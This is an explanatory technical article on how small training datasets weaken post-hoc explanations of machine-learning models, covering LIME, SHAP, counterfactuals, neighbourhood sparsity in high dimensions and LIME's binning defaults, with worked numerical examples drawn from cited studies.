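# How scarce training data degrades post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models

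## What post-hoc explanations take from the training data

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model behaves, and is produced after training without changing the model. Hospitals and banks use such explanations because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output. Analysts therefore treat these models as black boxes, which they can query with any input but cannot usefully read. The explanation depends on the model's outputs and, less visibly, on the data used to train it. When those data are scarce, the explanation can be wrong but look the same as a correct one.

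### One patient and one score

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict diabetes from the records of women of Pima heritage. The network takes eight variables, including age, body mass index (BMI) and number of pregnancies, and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives one woman a score of 0.8, and she asks why. Several methods can explain the score, but they do not all explain quite the same thing about it.

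*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME alters the woman's record many times, queries the model at each altered version (a perturbed point), and fits a simple linear model to the predictions, giving most weight to the versions closest to her record. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

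*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which starts from the average prediction. If that average is 0.35 and the woman's prediction is 0.8, SHAP divides the difference of 0.45 among the eight variables, using a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Glucose might receive 0.25 and BMI 0.12, with the other six variables making up the rest. Calculating a variable's share requires the model's output without that variable. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so SHAP substitutes values from other people's records. LIME and SHAP both produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction.

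A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different prediction. Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each woman's data that would bring her score to about 0.5. One woman would have needed a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, while another would have needed different levels of both glucose and insulin.

Gradient attributions measure how fast the score changes as each variable moves by a tiny amount from the woman's actual value. Computing this requires access to the model's internals, so the black-box description fits them only loosely. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, class them as saliency methods, distinct from perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model on inputs near the case being explained.

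### Where the training data enter

Post-hoc explanations depend on the training data first because the black-box model was fitted to them. The model's output stays close to real patients' outcomes where records are plentiful, but where there are almost none, it is an arbitrary result of the fitting procedure. An input in such a region is an unsupported point. SLDS-LMU's *Increasing Trust in Explanations*, a set of university lecture slides, lists the parts of an explanation that can fall in these regions: the synthetic data for LIME's surrogate, the recombined records that SHAP evaluates, and the counterfactual itself. A plain gradient uses no synthetic records, but it still depends on how well the data constrained the model around the patient.

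Explanation methods also draw synthetic values, and replacements for absent ones, from the distribution of the training data. SHAP takes them from a set of records called the background dataset. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's attribution as its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose the weight is 0.004 per unit of glucose and the patient's glucose is 160. The attribution is 0.16 if the background average is 120. If the average is 130, which another small sample might easily produce, the attribution is 0.12, a quarter less, even though the patient, the model and the score are unchanged. The data also help determine which counterfactual counts as nearest. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data, so a given change counts for less in a variable that ranges widely, and they cap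 values at the range of the training records.

Some methods use real neighbours instead of synthetic points. Deterministic LIME, for example, clusters the training records and fits its surrogate to the cluster nearest the patient. Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ITL-LIME* that a small sample can degrade the clustering and therefore the explanation.

Finally, checking an explanation also requires records. Raza and colleagues scored each explanation method on 40 randomly chosen records from each of four small health datasets. Forty is a reasonable number for an average, but a patient group that makes up 5% of a dataset would contribute only about two people to that sample.

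### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Scarce training data does not by itself limit how closely a post-hoc explanation can match the model. Once trained, the model is fixed, and an analyst can query it without limit, whether it was trained on sixty patients or sixty thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the time needed to produce a LIME explanation depends on the number of queries and how long each takes, not on the size of the dataset; 5,000 queries to a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. The surrogate often limits the match more than the amount of training data does, because a linear formula cannot follow a model that curves sharply around the patient whose prediction is being explained.

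Scarcity does affect which inputs the explanation method queries, which model training produces, and what anyone may infer from the result. What one may infer also depends on what the explanation is for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) contrast two users of SHAP. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, because changing a feature that the model ignores will not change the decision. A biologist ranking genes for further testing cares much more about the disease than about the particular model. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of SHAP. The version that follows correlations in the data recovered more of the 40 causal genes they had planted among 1,000, while the version that credits only the features the model uses produced better advice for loan applicants. For a mortality model that did not use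 BMI, the first version gave BMI some credit and the second gave it none.

Most doctors are closer to the biologist than to the loan applicant, and for them the inference from the explanation to the disease is weaker than it looks. Wachter and colleagues write that their own counterfactuals describe the model's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality". An insulin level of 154.3 would change the woman's score, but the method doesn't show whether it would change her chance of diabetes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes this a general argument. One check compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and another compares the explanation with the model. Neither takes the workings of the disease as an input, so passing both, even perfectly, cannot establish a mechanism. A model may predict very well from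 something that merely accompanies the cause.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more hopeful, and describes a cycle in which explanations suggest hypotheses and experiments then test them. Oh and Jin also accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that outside evidence supports them, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. Both are hard to apply to small datasets, because the model's accuracy is in doubt and the further data that could test a hypothesis are often missing.

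### Fidelity, stability and robustness

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and sorts the measures into 41 groups. Few of the measures come with a threshold for what counts as good. Three distinct properties matter most for small data.

**Fidelity** is how closely an explanation reproduces the black-box model's outputs. Raza and colleagues measured it by treating the model's predictions as the correct answers and scoring the surrogate against them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Ordinary LIME scored between 0.56 and 0.81 across their four datasets and two types of model. When they scored LIME's surrogates against the true labels of real test records, the range was 0.40 to 0.70. Only the former is fidelity. (Dembinsky and colleagues ask for more under the same name, namely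 that the explanation reflect the model's true reasoning, and a surrogate can match outputs without doing that.)

**Stability** is agreement between explanations of the same input when some stated part of the procedure is repeated. A common measure takes the k most important features from each of two runs and computes their Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either:

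J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one run returns glucose, BMI and age, and the next returns glucose, BMI and insulin, the lists share two of four distinct features, and this single swap lowers J from 1 to 0.5. In Raza and colleagues' experiments, LIME's average J over five runs was between 0.79 and 0.92. If every disagreement were a single swap, an average of 0.79 would mean that the top three differed in about two of every five comparisons. The runs repeated the explanation on the same model, so they don't measure the effect of retraining.

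**Robustness** is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, which searches a small ball of radius ε around the patient x for the worst case:

L(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within ε of x

Here g(x) is the list of attributions. Suppose a second patient lies 0.1 away on standardised scales, and the attributions for two features change from (0.30, 0.10) to (0.22, 0.16). That is also a distance of 0.1, so the ratio is 1. Larger values mean a more fragile explanation, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola stress that no single value is ideal. In one of their image examples, the model's confidence went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 while the gradient explanation changed markedly. They also define a version that uses only real records as neighbours, for data such as categories where tiny changes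 make no sense, and applied it to a test set of about 600. In a much smaller set, there may be no other patient within the chosen distance, and the estimate then cannot be calculated.

Smoothing can make explanations more robust. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a variant of LIME, the explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the noise. Wider noise makes explanations steadier, but it also moves the queries further from the patient.

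A high score on one property does not guarantee a high score on the others. A method that returned the same three features for every patient would be perfectly stable and robust but useless. Less extreme cases occur in practice. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP reaches perfect stability on a diabetes dataset because its output barely varies between runs, so the score reflects the algorithm rather than diabetes. *φ-Table* (2025) reports a dataset on which the SHAP ranking is stable but the accompanying summary has lower fidelity than on several other datasets.

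### Monte Carlo error and training-sample error

Two runs of LIME on the same woman and the same model may produce different lists because each run draws different random queries. This Monte Carlo error has little to do with scarce training data, and more computation reduces it. A hundred times as many queries typically cut it to about a tenth. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew early attention to such uncertainty in LIME. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures it with 5,000 perturbed points per explanation, on a dataset with 32,561 training rows.

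Training-sample error comes from having one particular finite dataset, so more computation does not reduce it. If different patients had come through the clinic, training would have produced a different model, and the explanation would have been computed from different averages and neighbours.

Whether the first part of this, the change of model, is an error at all depends on the question. For the woman who wants to know why this model gave her 0.8, it is not, since the model is what it is. For a claim about diabetes it may be the largest error there is. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, set this out by comparing the explanation of the fitted model, Ψ(f̂), with the same explanation applied to the true relationship, Ψ(f). Averaged over the models that training might have produced,

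E[(Ψ(f̂) − Ψ(f))²] = bias² + variance

An analyst who fixes one model and reports only the Monte Carlo error leaves out the variance between models and so understates the uncertainty about the world.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, simulated datasets of 1,250 records, refitted the model 30 times on fresh data, and drew partial dependence curves, which plot the average prediction as one feature varies. For a well-tuned ensemble of decision trees, one feature's curve had a total variance of 0.0217, of which 0.0209 came from differences between the fitted models. An analyst with a single model would have seen almost none of this variance. The simulations had few features and only two model classes, so the proportion will not carry over directly to clinical data.

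Reducing the remaining variance in that study would take more real records, not more computing time, even though the literature describes the averaging behind the curves as Monte Carlo integration. When Heiß and colleagues estimated a curve for a deliberately overfitted model on 250 held-out records instead of all 1,250, this part of the variance rose about fivefold, from 0.0029 to 0.0146. More computing time would not reduce this variance in SHAP either, once it has used every record in the background dataset.

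### What counts as small

Raza and colleagues' "low-resource" datasets have between 523 and 763 records, with 10 or 16 features. Six hundred records would be plenty for a model with two features but very few for the 1,000 genes in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The number of patients who develop the disease also matters. If 8% of 600 patients do, the model has 48 cases to learn from. If the woman asking about her score belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the records, that group has 60 patients and, at the same rate, about five cases. How much the other 540 records can help depends on how similar the groups are, and five cases are too few to determine that.

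## Why neighbourhoods are nearly empty in small datasets

A local explanation describes how a model behaves around one patient, so the number of records near that patient matters. A dataset of a few hundred people with about ten features usually has almost none. Methods that use real neighbours then have few records to use, and methods that generate synthetic neighbours query the model in regions with no training data.

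### The distance to the nearest record

Suppose N records lie evenly throughout a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, one for each feature, with the patient at the centre. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so any one record falls within distance r of her with probability r^d. All N records fall outside that distance with probability (1 − r^d)^N. Setting this probability to one half and solving for r gives the median distance to the nearest record:

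r = (1 − (1/2)^(1/N))^(1/d)

| Records | Median distance, 2 features | Median distance, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.33 |

With 500 records and ten features, the patient's nearest neighbour is typically more than halfway to the edge of the data. Increasing the dataset from 50 records to 50,000 brings the nearest neighbour about thirty times closer with two features, but only twice as close with ten. With ten features, it would take about seven billion records to bring the nearest neighbour within a tenth of the distance to the edge.

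The number of neighbours also falls as dimensions are added. Of 500 records in two dimensions, an average of 125 (500 × 0.5²) lie within 0.5 of the patient. In ten dimensions, the average is about half a record (500 × 0.5^10), and 61% of such datasets have no record within that distance.

In ten dimensions, 65% of the records lie in the outermost tenth of the radius, compared with 19% in two dimensions. A typical patient is therefore near the edge, with most of her neighbours on one side, which makes the patient at the centre an unusually favourable case.

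### Few neighbours or distant ones

Many local explanations give each feature a slope, which is how much the prediction changes when that feature changes a little. Fitting a linear formula in d features takes at least d + 1 points, one for the overall level and one for each slope. With exactly d + 1 points, the formula passes through every point and so fits any accidental variation in them. In practice, an analyst wants several times more points.

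In a dataset of 500 records with ten features, a neighbourhood around the patient at the centre needs a radius of 0.68 to contain, on average, the minimum of 11 records for fitting a linear model. To contain 110 records, or ten per coefficient, it needs a radius of 0.86. With two features, the corresponding radii are 0.08 and 0.24. So in ten dimensions, a narrow neighbourhood has too few records to fit a slope, and one with enough records covers most of the range of the data and is hardly local.

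The datasets used to test these methods are often in this position. *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria* (Pawar, Beder and colleagues, 2024) compared LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals on three medical datasets. *Nearest Neighbour Based Estimates of Gradients* (Ausset, Clémençon and Portier, 2020) tested a slope estimator on several others, including one of gasoline spectra with far more features than records. The last column below shows the share of each feature's range that a box around a mid-range patient would have to cover to contain the minimum number of records, if the records were evenly spread.

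| Dataset | Source | Records | Features | Minimum points | Share of each range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Pawar and colleagues | 768 | 7 | 8 | 52% |
| Heart disease | Pawar and colleagues | 297 | 13 | 14 | 79% |
| Cervical cancer | Pawar and colleagues | 1,256 | 24 | 25 | 85% |
| Breast cancer | Ausset and colleagues | 569 | 30 | 31 | 91% |
| Gasoline spectra | Ausset and colleagues | 60 | 401 | 402 | impossible |

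Real records are not evenly spread, and a feature such as sex has only two values, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They still show that a larger dataset can have emptier neighbourhoods. The cervical cancer dataset has four times as many records as the heart disease one, but its 11 extra features more than offset this. Pawar and colleagues filled their neighbourhoods with perturbed points made from training values, keeping those closest to the patient. This method can generate any number of points, but it adds no data from new patients.

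### What more records buy

The choice of radius is a trade between two kinds of error. Take the version of the problem in which an analyst wants the slope of the true risk and has only patients' outcomes to estimate it from. The standard method, local linear regression, picks the level a and the slopes b that minimise

Σ (Yᵢ − a − b·(Xᵢ − x))²

over the records within distance r of the patient x, where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the features and outcome of record i.

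The first error is variance. Outcomes scatter around the true risk with some standard deviation σ. If k records are spread evenly through a neighbourhood of radius r in d features, the variance of each slope is roughly σ²(d + 2)/(k r²), so it falls with more records or a wider spread. A yes-or-no outcome that occurs in 35% of patients has a σ of about 0.48. With two features, 500 records and a radius of 0.5, the neighbourhood has 125 records and the standard error of the slope is about 0.17. Even then, a risk that rose by 30 percentage points between the centre and the edge of the data would be less than two standard errors from no effect. With ten features, the same precision takes about the same number of records, but the radius must grow to 0.87 to include them.

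The second error is bias, which comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose risk depends on BMI as z², where z is the distance from a healthy value, and the patient is exactly at that value, where the true slope is zero. If her neighbours lie evenly on both sides, the errors cancel and the fitted slope is also zero. If they are all heavier than she is, the fitted slope equals the radius of the neighbourhood, which is 0.1 for a narrow one and 0.8 for a wide one. A doctor would read a slope of 0.8 as a strong effect of BMI, although BMI has no effect at this patient's value.

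Ruppert and Wand (1994), in *Multivariate Locally Weighted Least Squares Regression*, worked out the bias and variance of such fits with several features, and Lu (1996) extended the analysis to the slopes. In *Local Linear Regression on Manifolds and its Geometric Interpretation*, Cheng and Wu (2012) give the slope's error in a form that makes the trade easy to see. For a patient well inside the data, with the constants written as A and B,

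mean squared error ≈ A r⁴ + B / (N r^(d+2))

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The radius that minimises their sum shrinks like N^(−1/(d+6)), and the mean squared error then falls like N^(−4/(d+6)). Stone proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) that this is the best possible rate for estimating a slope when the analyst knows only that the true function has three derivatives.

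Halving the mean squared error therefore takes 2^((d+6)/4) times as many records, where d is the number of features. With two features that is four times as many, so a hospital with 500 records would need 2,000. With ten features it is 16 times as many, or 8,000 records. Halving the typical size of the error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, takes 16 times as many records with two features and 256 times as many with ten.

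Near the edge of the data, the errors on opposite sides no longer cancel. The squared bias is of order r² instead of r⁴, and Cheng and Wu's formulas give a mean squared error of order N^(−2/(d+4)). Halving it then takes eight times as many records in two dimensions and 128 times as many in ten. This case is more relevant for small datasets because a neighbourhood of radius 0.87 extends past the edge of the data for practically every patient.

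These rates describe how error shrinks as datasets grow, but they don't give its size at any particular N. Ausset and colleagues proved a bound that does hold at finite N, for a slope fitted to the k nearest records with a penalty that favours zero slopes. It has the same two parts, a noise term divided by the radius and a curvature term multiplied by it, but the constant in front is 576, so the bound is more useful for showing how error scales than for estimating its size. The penalty helps when only a few features matter near the patient, because the bound grows with the square root of the number of features that have a real effect, and the total number of features enters the noise term only through a logarithm. But the radius still depends on every feature. Adding ten irrelevant laboratory values pushes the nearest records further away, even if the fit correctly gives each of those values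 a slope of zero.

### When everyone is about equally far away

Distance becomes less informative as features are added. For two random points in a cube with sides of length 1, the lecture notes *curse of dimensionality* give a typical distance of √(d/6), where d is the number of features. This is 0.58 with two features, 1.29 with ten and 12.9 with 1,000, the number of genes in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The spread around the typical distance stays at about 0.24, so it falls from about 40% of that distance to about 20% and then to 2%.

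With ten features, the distances to near and far points still differ usefully, but with 1,000 they differ very little. Weights based on proximity, such as LIME's, are then nearly equal for all points or, if the kernel width is narrow, close to zero for all of them. Small choices of scale also start to determine which records count as neighbours. For example, recording age in decades instead of years, without standardising it, can replace most of the records nearest to a patient.

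### When real data fill fewer dimensions

This calculation assumes that the features vary independently, but in real patients insulin tends to rise with glucose, and BMI with weight. If ten measurements mostly reflect four underlying quantities, the records lie close to a four-dimensional surface inside the ten-dimensional space. The number of nearby records then depends on this intrinsic dimension of four. About 31 of 500 records would lie within half the radius of the data, instead of an average of half a record, and 31 are enough to fit four slopes roughly.

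Cheng and Wu proved that the error rate for estimated slopes along such a surface depends on its intrinsic dimension, not on the number of features. One of their test datasets has 698 images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, but only three quantities vary between the images. Halving the mean squared error takes about five times as many records in three dimensions and would be impractical in 4,096.

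They also simulated a two-dimensional surface curled up in four dimensions. Their method, which fits the regression on an estimate of the surface, was compared with four methods that fit in the full space. With 1,500 points and the lower of two noise levels, the average prediction error was 1.87 for their method and 2.55 for the others. With 1,000 points, the errors rose to 2.33 and about 3.42, so using the estimated surface helped somewhat more when there were fewer data. They compared predictions, not slopes, and even the smaller sample was larger than many clinical datasets.

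Whether a hospital can count on this depends partly on measurement. The theory assumes that the features contain no measurement error and that there are many more records than intrinsic dimensions. Noisy laboratory values thicken the surface, and the analyst has to find it using the same sparse neighbours that were too few to begin with. (A method can benefit from low intrinsic dimension without estimating the surface, simply because real neighbours are closer than the feature count suggests.)

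A harder limit is that records on a surface determine only the slopes along it. If insulin always rises with glucose, the data show how risk changes when both rise together, but not how it changes when insulin rises and glucose stays fixed. A feature attribution gives each of the two a separate number, so the information needed to separate their effects has to come from somewhere other than the records. Synthetic points that vary each feature independently provide a separation, but they lie off the surface, where the favourable geometry no longer applies.

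### Slopes without label noise

The variance formula above is for slopes fitted to patients' outcomes. An explanation of the model uses the model's outputs instead. Most trained models are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same score and there is no label noise to average out. The error then depends on how much the model curves and where the points are.

Suppose the model's score has a slope of 0.3 in standardised glucose and a second derivative of 0.4. Comparing the score at the patient with the score 0.1 away gives a slope of 0.32. A step of 0.01 gives 0.302, so the smaller step is more accurate. If we instead compare the yes-or-no outcomes of two real patients the same distances apart, the standard deviation of the estimated slope is about 7 for the larger step and 70 for the smaller one, so here the smaller step is far worse.

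Researchers in derivative-free optimisation, who estimate slopes from function values alone, have bounded the error in these estimates when the values are noise-free. *Adaptive Interpolation Strategies in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2015) gives a bound for a linear formula through d + 1 points. The error in the slope is at most a constant times the radius, and the constant depends on how quickly the slope changes, on d, and on the arrangement of the points. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) extends this kind of bound to function values that contain errors.

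Points that nearly line up cannot separate the effects of the features. If BMI and weight rise together in all eleven points, even exact scores will not show which of them the model responds to. An analyst who chooses the queries can avoid this by changing one feature at a time, but methods that fit a surrogate to real neighbours, such as deterministic LIME, cannot. Those neighbours are also far away. With 500 records in ten dimensions, even the closest is typically at a distance of 0.52, over which a curved model can change a great deal. Scarce data therefore cause a curvature error here even though the scores are exact.

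For a smooth model, eleven well-placed queries very close to the patient are enough to find its slopes in ten features almost exactly, however few patients it was trained on. Tree ensembles are an exception. *Locally Linear Generalized Single Index Regression* (2026) points out that the standard error formulas for local slopes need at least two continuous derivatives. A random forest doesn't have these because its score moves in steps, and its exact slope is zero almost everywhere. To get a useful number, an analyst has to use a neighbourhood wide enough to cross several steps, and the result then depends on the width.

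### LIME and SHAP on short and long viewing histories

A surrogate's coefficients vary with the random queries even when the model's outputs are exact. An experiment on film recommendations found that this variance affects the two methods differently. The researchers used a neural network trained on MovieLens 20M, a public dataset of film ratings. Each user is represented by a list of 20,108 zeros and ones that records which films they have interacted with. The researchers used both methods to explain the network's top recommendation for each of 10,000 users outside the training set, with 5,000 queries per explanation.

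The study scored each explanation by removing the films the explanation ranked as most important from the user's history, six at a time and up to about thirty, and measuring how far the recommended film fell in the network's ranking. A bigger fall meant a better explanation. The study also divided users into eight equal groups by the length of their histories. SHAP did better than LIME overall, and significantly better for users with the shortest histories, but LIME did better for those with the longest.

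The researchers then repeated the explanations for 1,000 users, using 50 resampled sets of queries for each. In all eight groups, SHAP had higher bias and lower variance than LIME. The reduction in variance was large and the extra bias small for short histories, while for long histories the reduction was small and the extra bias large. They attributed this to a constraint that LIME lacks: SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference from a baseline score, here that of a user with no history. When they added the constraint to LIME, the new version performed significantly better than ordinary LIME and was statistically indistinguishable from SHAP for the first twenty films removed. Since LIME's sampling was unchanged, this is good evidence that the constraint was the cause.

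The constraint fixes the intercept and one coefficient. For a user with 20 films, LIME estimates 21 numbers, so the constraint removes about a tenth of them. For a user with 300 films, it removes less than 1%. That may be why the constraint helped mainly with short histories.

"Sparse" in this experiment means that a user has a short history, not that the network had few training records. The network was the same throughout, so the variance was Monte Carlo error from the queries rather than training-sample error. The result supports the idea that a more rigid surrogate can do better when there is little to fit it to, but it doesn't show that SHAP is the safer choice for a hospital with 300 patients. The benefit also depends on the baseline. A user may have watched nothing, but no patient has a glucose and BMI of zero. Even for recommendations, *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via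 Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) replaces the single fixed baseline with several plausible user profiles drawn from the data, which would be hard to find in a small dataset.

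## LIME and counterfactuals at points no training record supports

When a patient has few real neighbours, LIME generates synthetic ones, and a counterfactual explanation is itself a synthetic patient. The model scores all of these inputs, even if the training data contain no one similar. The explanation does not show which scores are supported by similar training records.

### How tabular LIME builds an explanation

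The version of LIME for tabular data needs a dataset as well as a model. According to the library's tutorial on nbviewer, it uses the dataset to calculate the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each numerical feature, and the frequency of each value of a categorical one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), who analysed the default version mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, note that this dataset need not be the model's own training set. A small hospital using a model trained on 60,000 patients elsewhere might give LIME only its own 40 records, so the statistics behind the explanation would come from very little data.

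For numerical features, the default procedure has five steps:

1. LIME cuts each feature at its quartiles, which gives four bins, and stores the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
2. It creates 5,000 perturbed points. For each feature it picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. It draws every feature independently of the others.
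3. It queries the model at each perturbed point.
4. It recodes each feature as 1 if the point is in the same bin as the patient and 0 if not, and gives points with more zeros less weight.
5. It fits a linear formula to the model's scores, using the recoded features and the weights.

The fit minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where f(xᵢ) is the model's score at perturbed point i, πᵢ is the point's weight, and zᵢⱼ is its 0 or 1 for feature j. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. At its default strength of λ = 1, with 5,000 points and ten features, it shrinks them by only about 0.2%.

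Each coefficient βⱼ compares the scores of points in the patient's bin with the scores of points in the other three bins. A patient with a glucose of 160 might see "glucose above 140: +0.20". The 0.20 is not the model's slope at 160, and a patient with a glucose of 190 would get the same number if all her other features fell in the same bins as the first patient's.

### Checking the defaults

Descriptions of LIME differ in their settings, so the table compares the library's settings with those in two theoretical analyses. The library's settings come from LIME's documentation and the copy of its source code in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*. The earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covers a simplified version of the method.

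| Setting | Library default | *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* | *Explaining the Explainer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | Quartiles | Quartiles | Quartiles |
| Choice of bin | Training frequencies | Equal chances | Equal chances |
| Default kernel width, d features | 0.75√d | √(0.75d) | 0.75d |
| Linear fit | Ridge regression | Least squares | Least squares |
| Features in the explanation | Ten at most | All | All |

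Most of the differences are harmless. Each quartile bin holds about a quarter of the records, so drawing bins at their training frequencies is nearly the same as drawing them with equal probability.

The kernel width sets how quickly a point's weight falls as it becomes less like the patient. In the source code, a point that differs from the patient in m bins has the weight

π = exp(−m / (2 × width²))

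With the LIME library's kernel width, a point that shares all of the patient's bins has a weight of 1, and a point that shares none still has a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of features. The minimum weight rises to 0.51 with the width in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, and to 0.91 with the width in *Explaining the Explainer* when there are ten features.

Default LIME is much less local than its name suggests. A typical perturbed point differs from the patient in three quarters of her features. With ten features, the chance that a point shares all ten of her bins is about one in a million, so a set of 5,000 will almost never include one. By default, the points are spread across the whole range of the data, and those that resemble her get only slightly more weight. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, describe LIME as adding random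 noise to the patient's own values, but the library does this only if the user changes two settings.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the width does not affect the coefficients when the model is linear. For other models, it can affect them greatly. When the two researchers varied the width for a curved model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign, so a user could conclude that the feature raised the prediction or lowered it, depending on the width.

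### What the theory guarantees

With enough queries, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values, and Garreau and von Luxburg give formulas for these values. Their theorem requires more than 10¹⁶ queries for ten features and four bins, far too many to run. But in their experiments with linear models of 10 and 20 features, 5,000 queries gave averages close to the predicted values.

They also proved that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. So if LIME gives BMI a clearly non-zero coefficient, the model uses BMI.

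The guarantee does not cover the score itself. Patients who share every bin get the same surrogate, so if the model scores them differently, the surrogate must be wrong for some of them. Amparore and colleagues give an example from a drug-use survey with ten features. A random forest gave one person a score of 0.72, and LIME's surrogate, limited to four features, missed that score by an average of 0.22.

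### How small samples move the bins

The bins come from the data, so a different sample of patients gives different bins. For a feature with a standard normal distribution, the standard error of the first quartile is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n) / 0.318

where 0.318 is the height of the normal curve at that quartile. This is about 0.22 standard deviations with 40 records and 0.02 with 4,000.

Suppose glucose has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30, so the true first quartile is about 100. With 40 records, the standard error of the estimated quartile is about 6.5. A woman with a glucose of 97 belongs in the lowest bin, but about a third of samples that size would put her in the second. With 4,000 records, the standard error is 0.65 and almost no samples would misplace her.

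The change of bin has a large effect on her explanation. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficient is the model's slope multiplied by a contrast between bins. With four bins,

βⱼ = slope × (4/3) × (mean of the patient's bin − average of the four bin means)

If the slope is 0.004 per unit of glucose, her coefficient is about −0.20 if she is in the lowest bin and about −0.05 if she is in the second. The model, her record and her score are the same in both cases, but her glucose appears to have four times as large an effect in the lowest bin.

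Even when she stays in the lowest bin, the bin means vary from sample to sample, so her coefficient has a standard error of about 13% of its size with 40 records and 1.3% with 4,000.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 500 training records the estimated quartiles were already very close to the true ones. They expected trouble only for inputs near a bin edge. That is reasonable for one or two features, but with ten, most patients are near an edge in at least one feature. The table below compares two independent samples of the same size and assumes the ten features are independent.

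| Records in each sample | Patients who change bin on a given feature | Patients who change bin on at least one of ten | Patients outside the training range on at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24% | 94% | 39% |
| 500 | 7% | 51% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 22% | 0.5% |

If the hospital had collected a different 500 records, about half of all patients would have at least one feature in a different bin. Correlations between features would lower the figures for ten features, because the same patients would tend to be near several bin edges at once.

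The last column concerns a separate problem. LIME draws values only between the smallest and largest in its dataset. If a patient's glucose is higher than any in the dataset, no perturbed point has glucose as high as hers, and the theorem does not apply to her. With 40 records, this problem would affect about four in ten new patients.

Small samples can also reduce the number of bins. If many patients share a value, two quartiles may coincide and leave three bins instead of four. With an odd number of bins, the contrast can be close to zero for a patient in the middle one. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this by explaining a linear model with evenly spread features, using five bins instead of four. For a central input, every coefficient fell to nearly zero, even for features that strongly affected the prediction.

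All of this is training-sample error, so repeated runs of LIME on the same dataset, which share the same bins, do not reveal it.

### Impossible records at any sample size

LIME samples features independently, so it can generate combinations that no training record supports, and more data does not fix this. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are male and a tenth are pregnant. LIME draws sex and pregnancy separately, so 5% of its perturbed points (0.5 × 0.1), or about 250 out of 5,000, are pregnant men. This share depends only on how common each value is, so it is the same whether the hospital has 60 records or 60,000.

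Five per cent may sound too few to matter, but pregnant men make up half of all the pregnant points. The coefficient for pregnancy therefore depends on them almost as much as on pregnant women. Suppose that a model gives pregnant women a risk of 0.5 and everyone else a risk of 0.2. No training record shows what it should give pregnant men, so the answer depends on the type of model:

- A model that adds 0.3 for pregnancy, whatever the patient's sex, gives them 0.5. The coefficient is then 0.30.
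- A decision tree that splits on sex first, and considers pregnancy only for women, gives them 0.2. The average score of the pregnant points is then 0.35, and the coefficient is only 0.15.

(These figures ignore the kernel weights, which with ten features change them only slightly.)

The two models make the same prediction for every patient who could exist, but LIME's coefficient for pregnancy is twice as large in one as in the other. In both models, pregnancy changes the prediction for a pregnant woman by 0.30. Each coefficient accurately describes its model's average behavior over LIME's perturbed points, but a doctor would read it as a statement about pregnant women.

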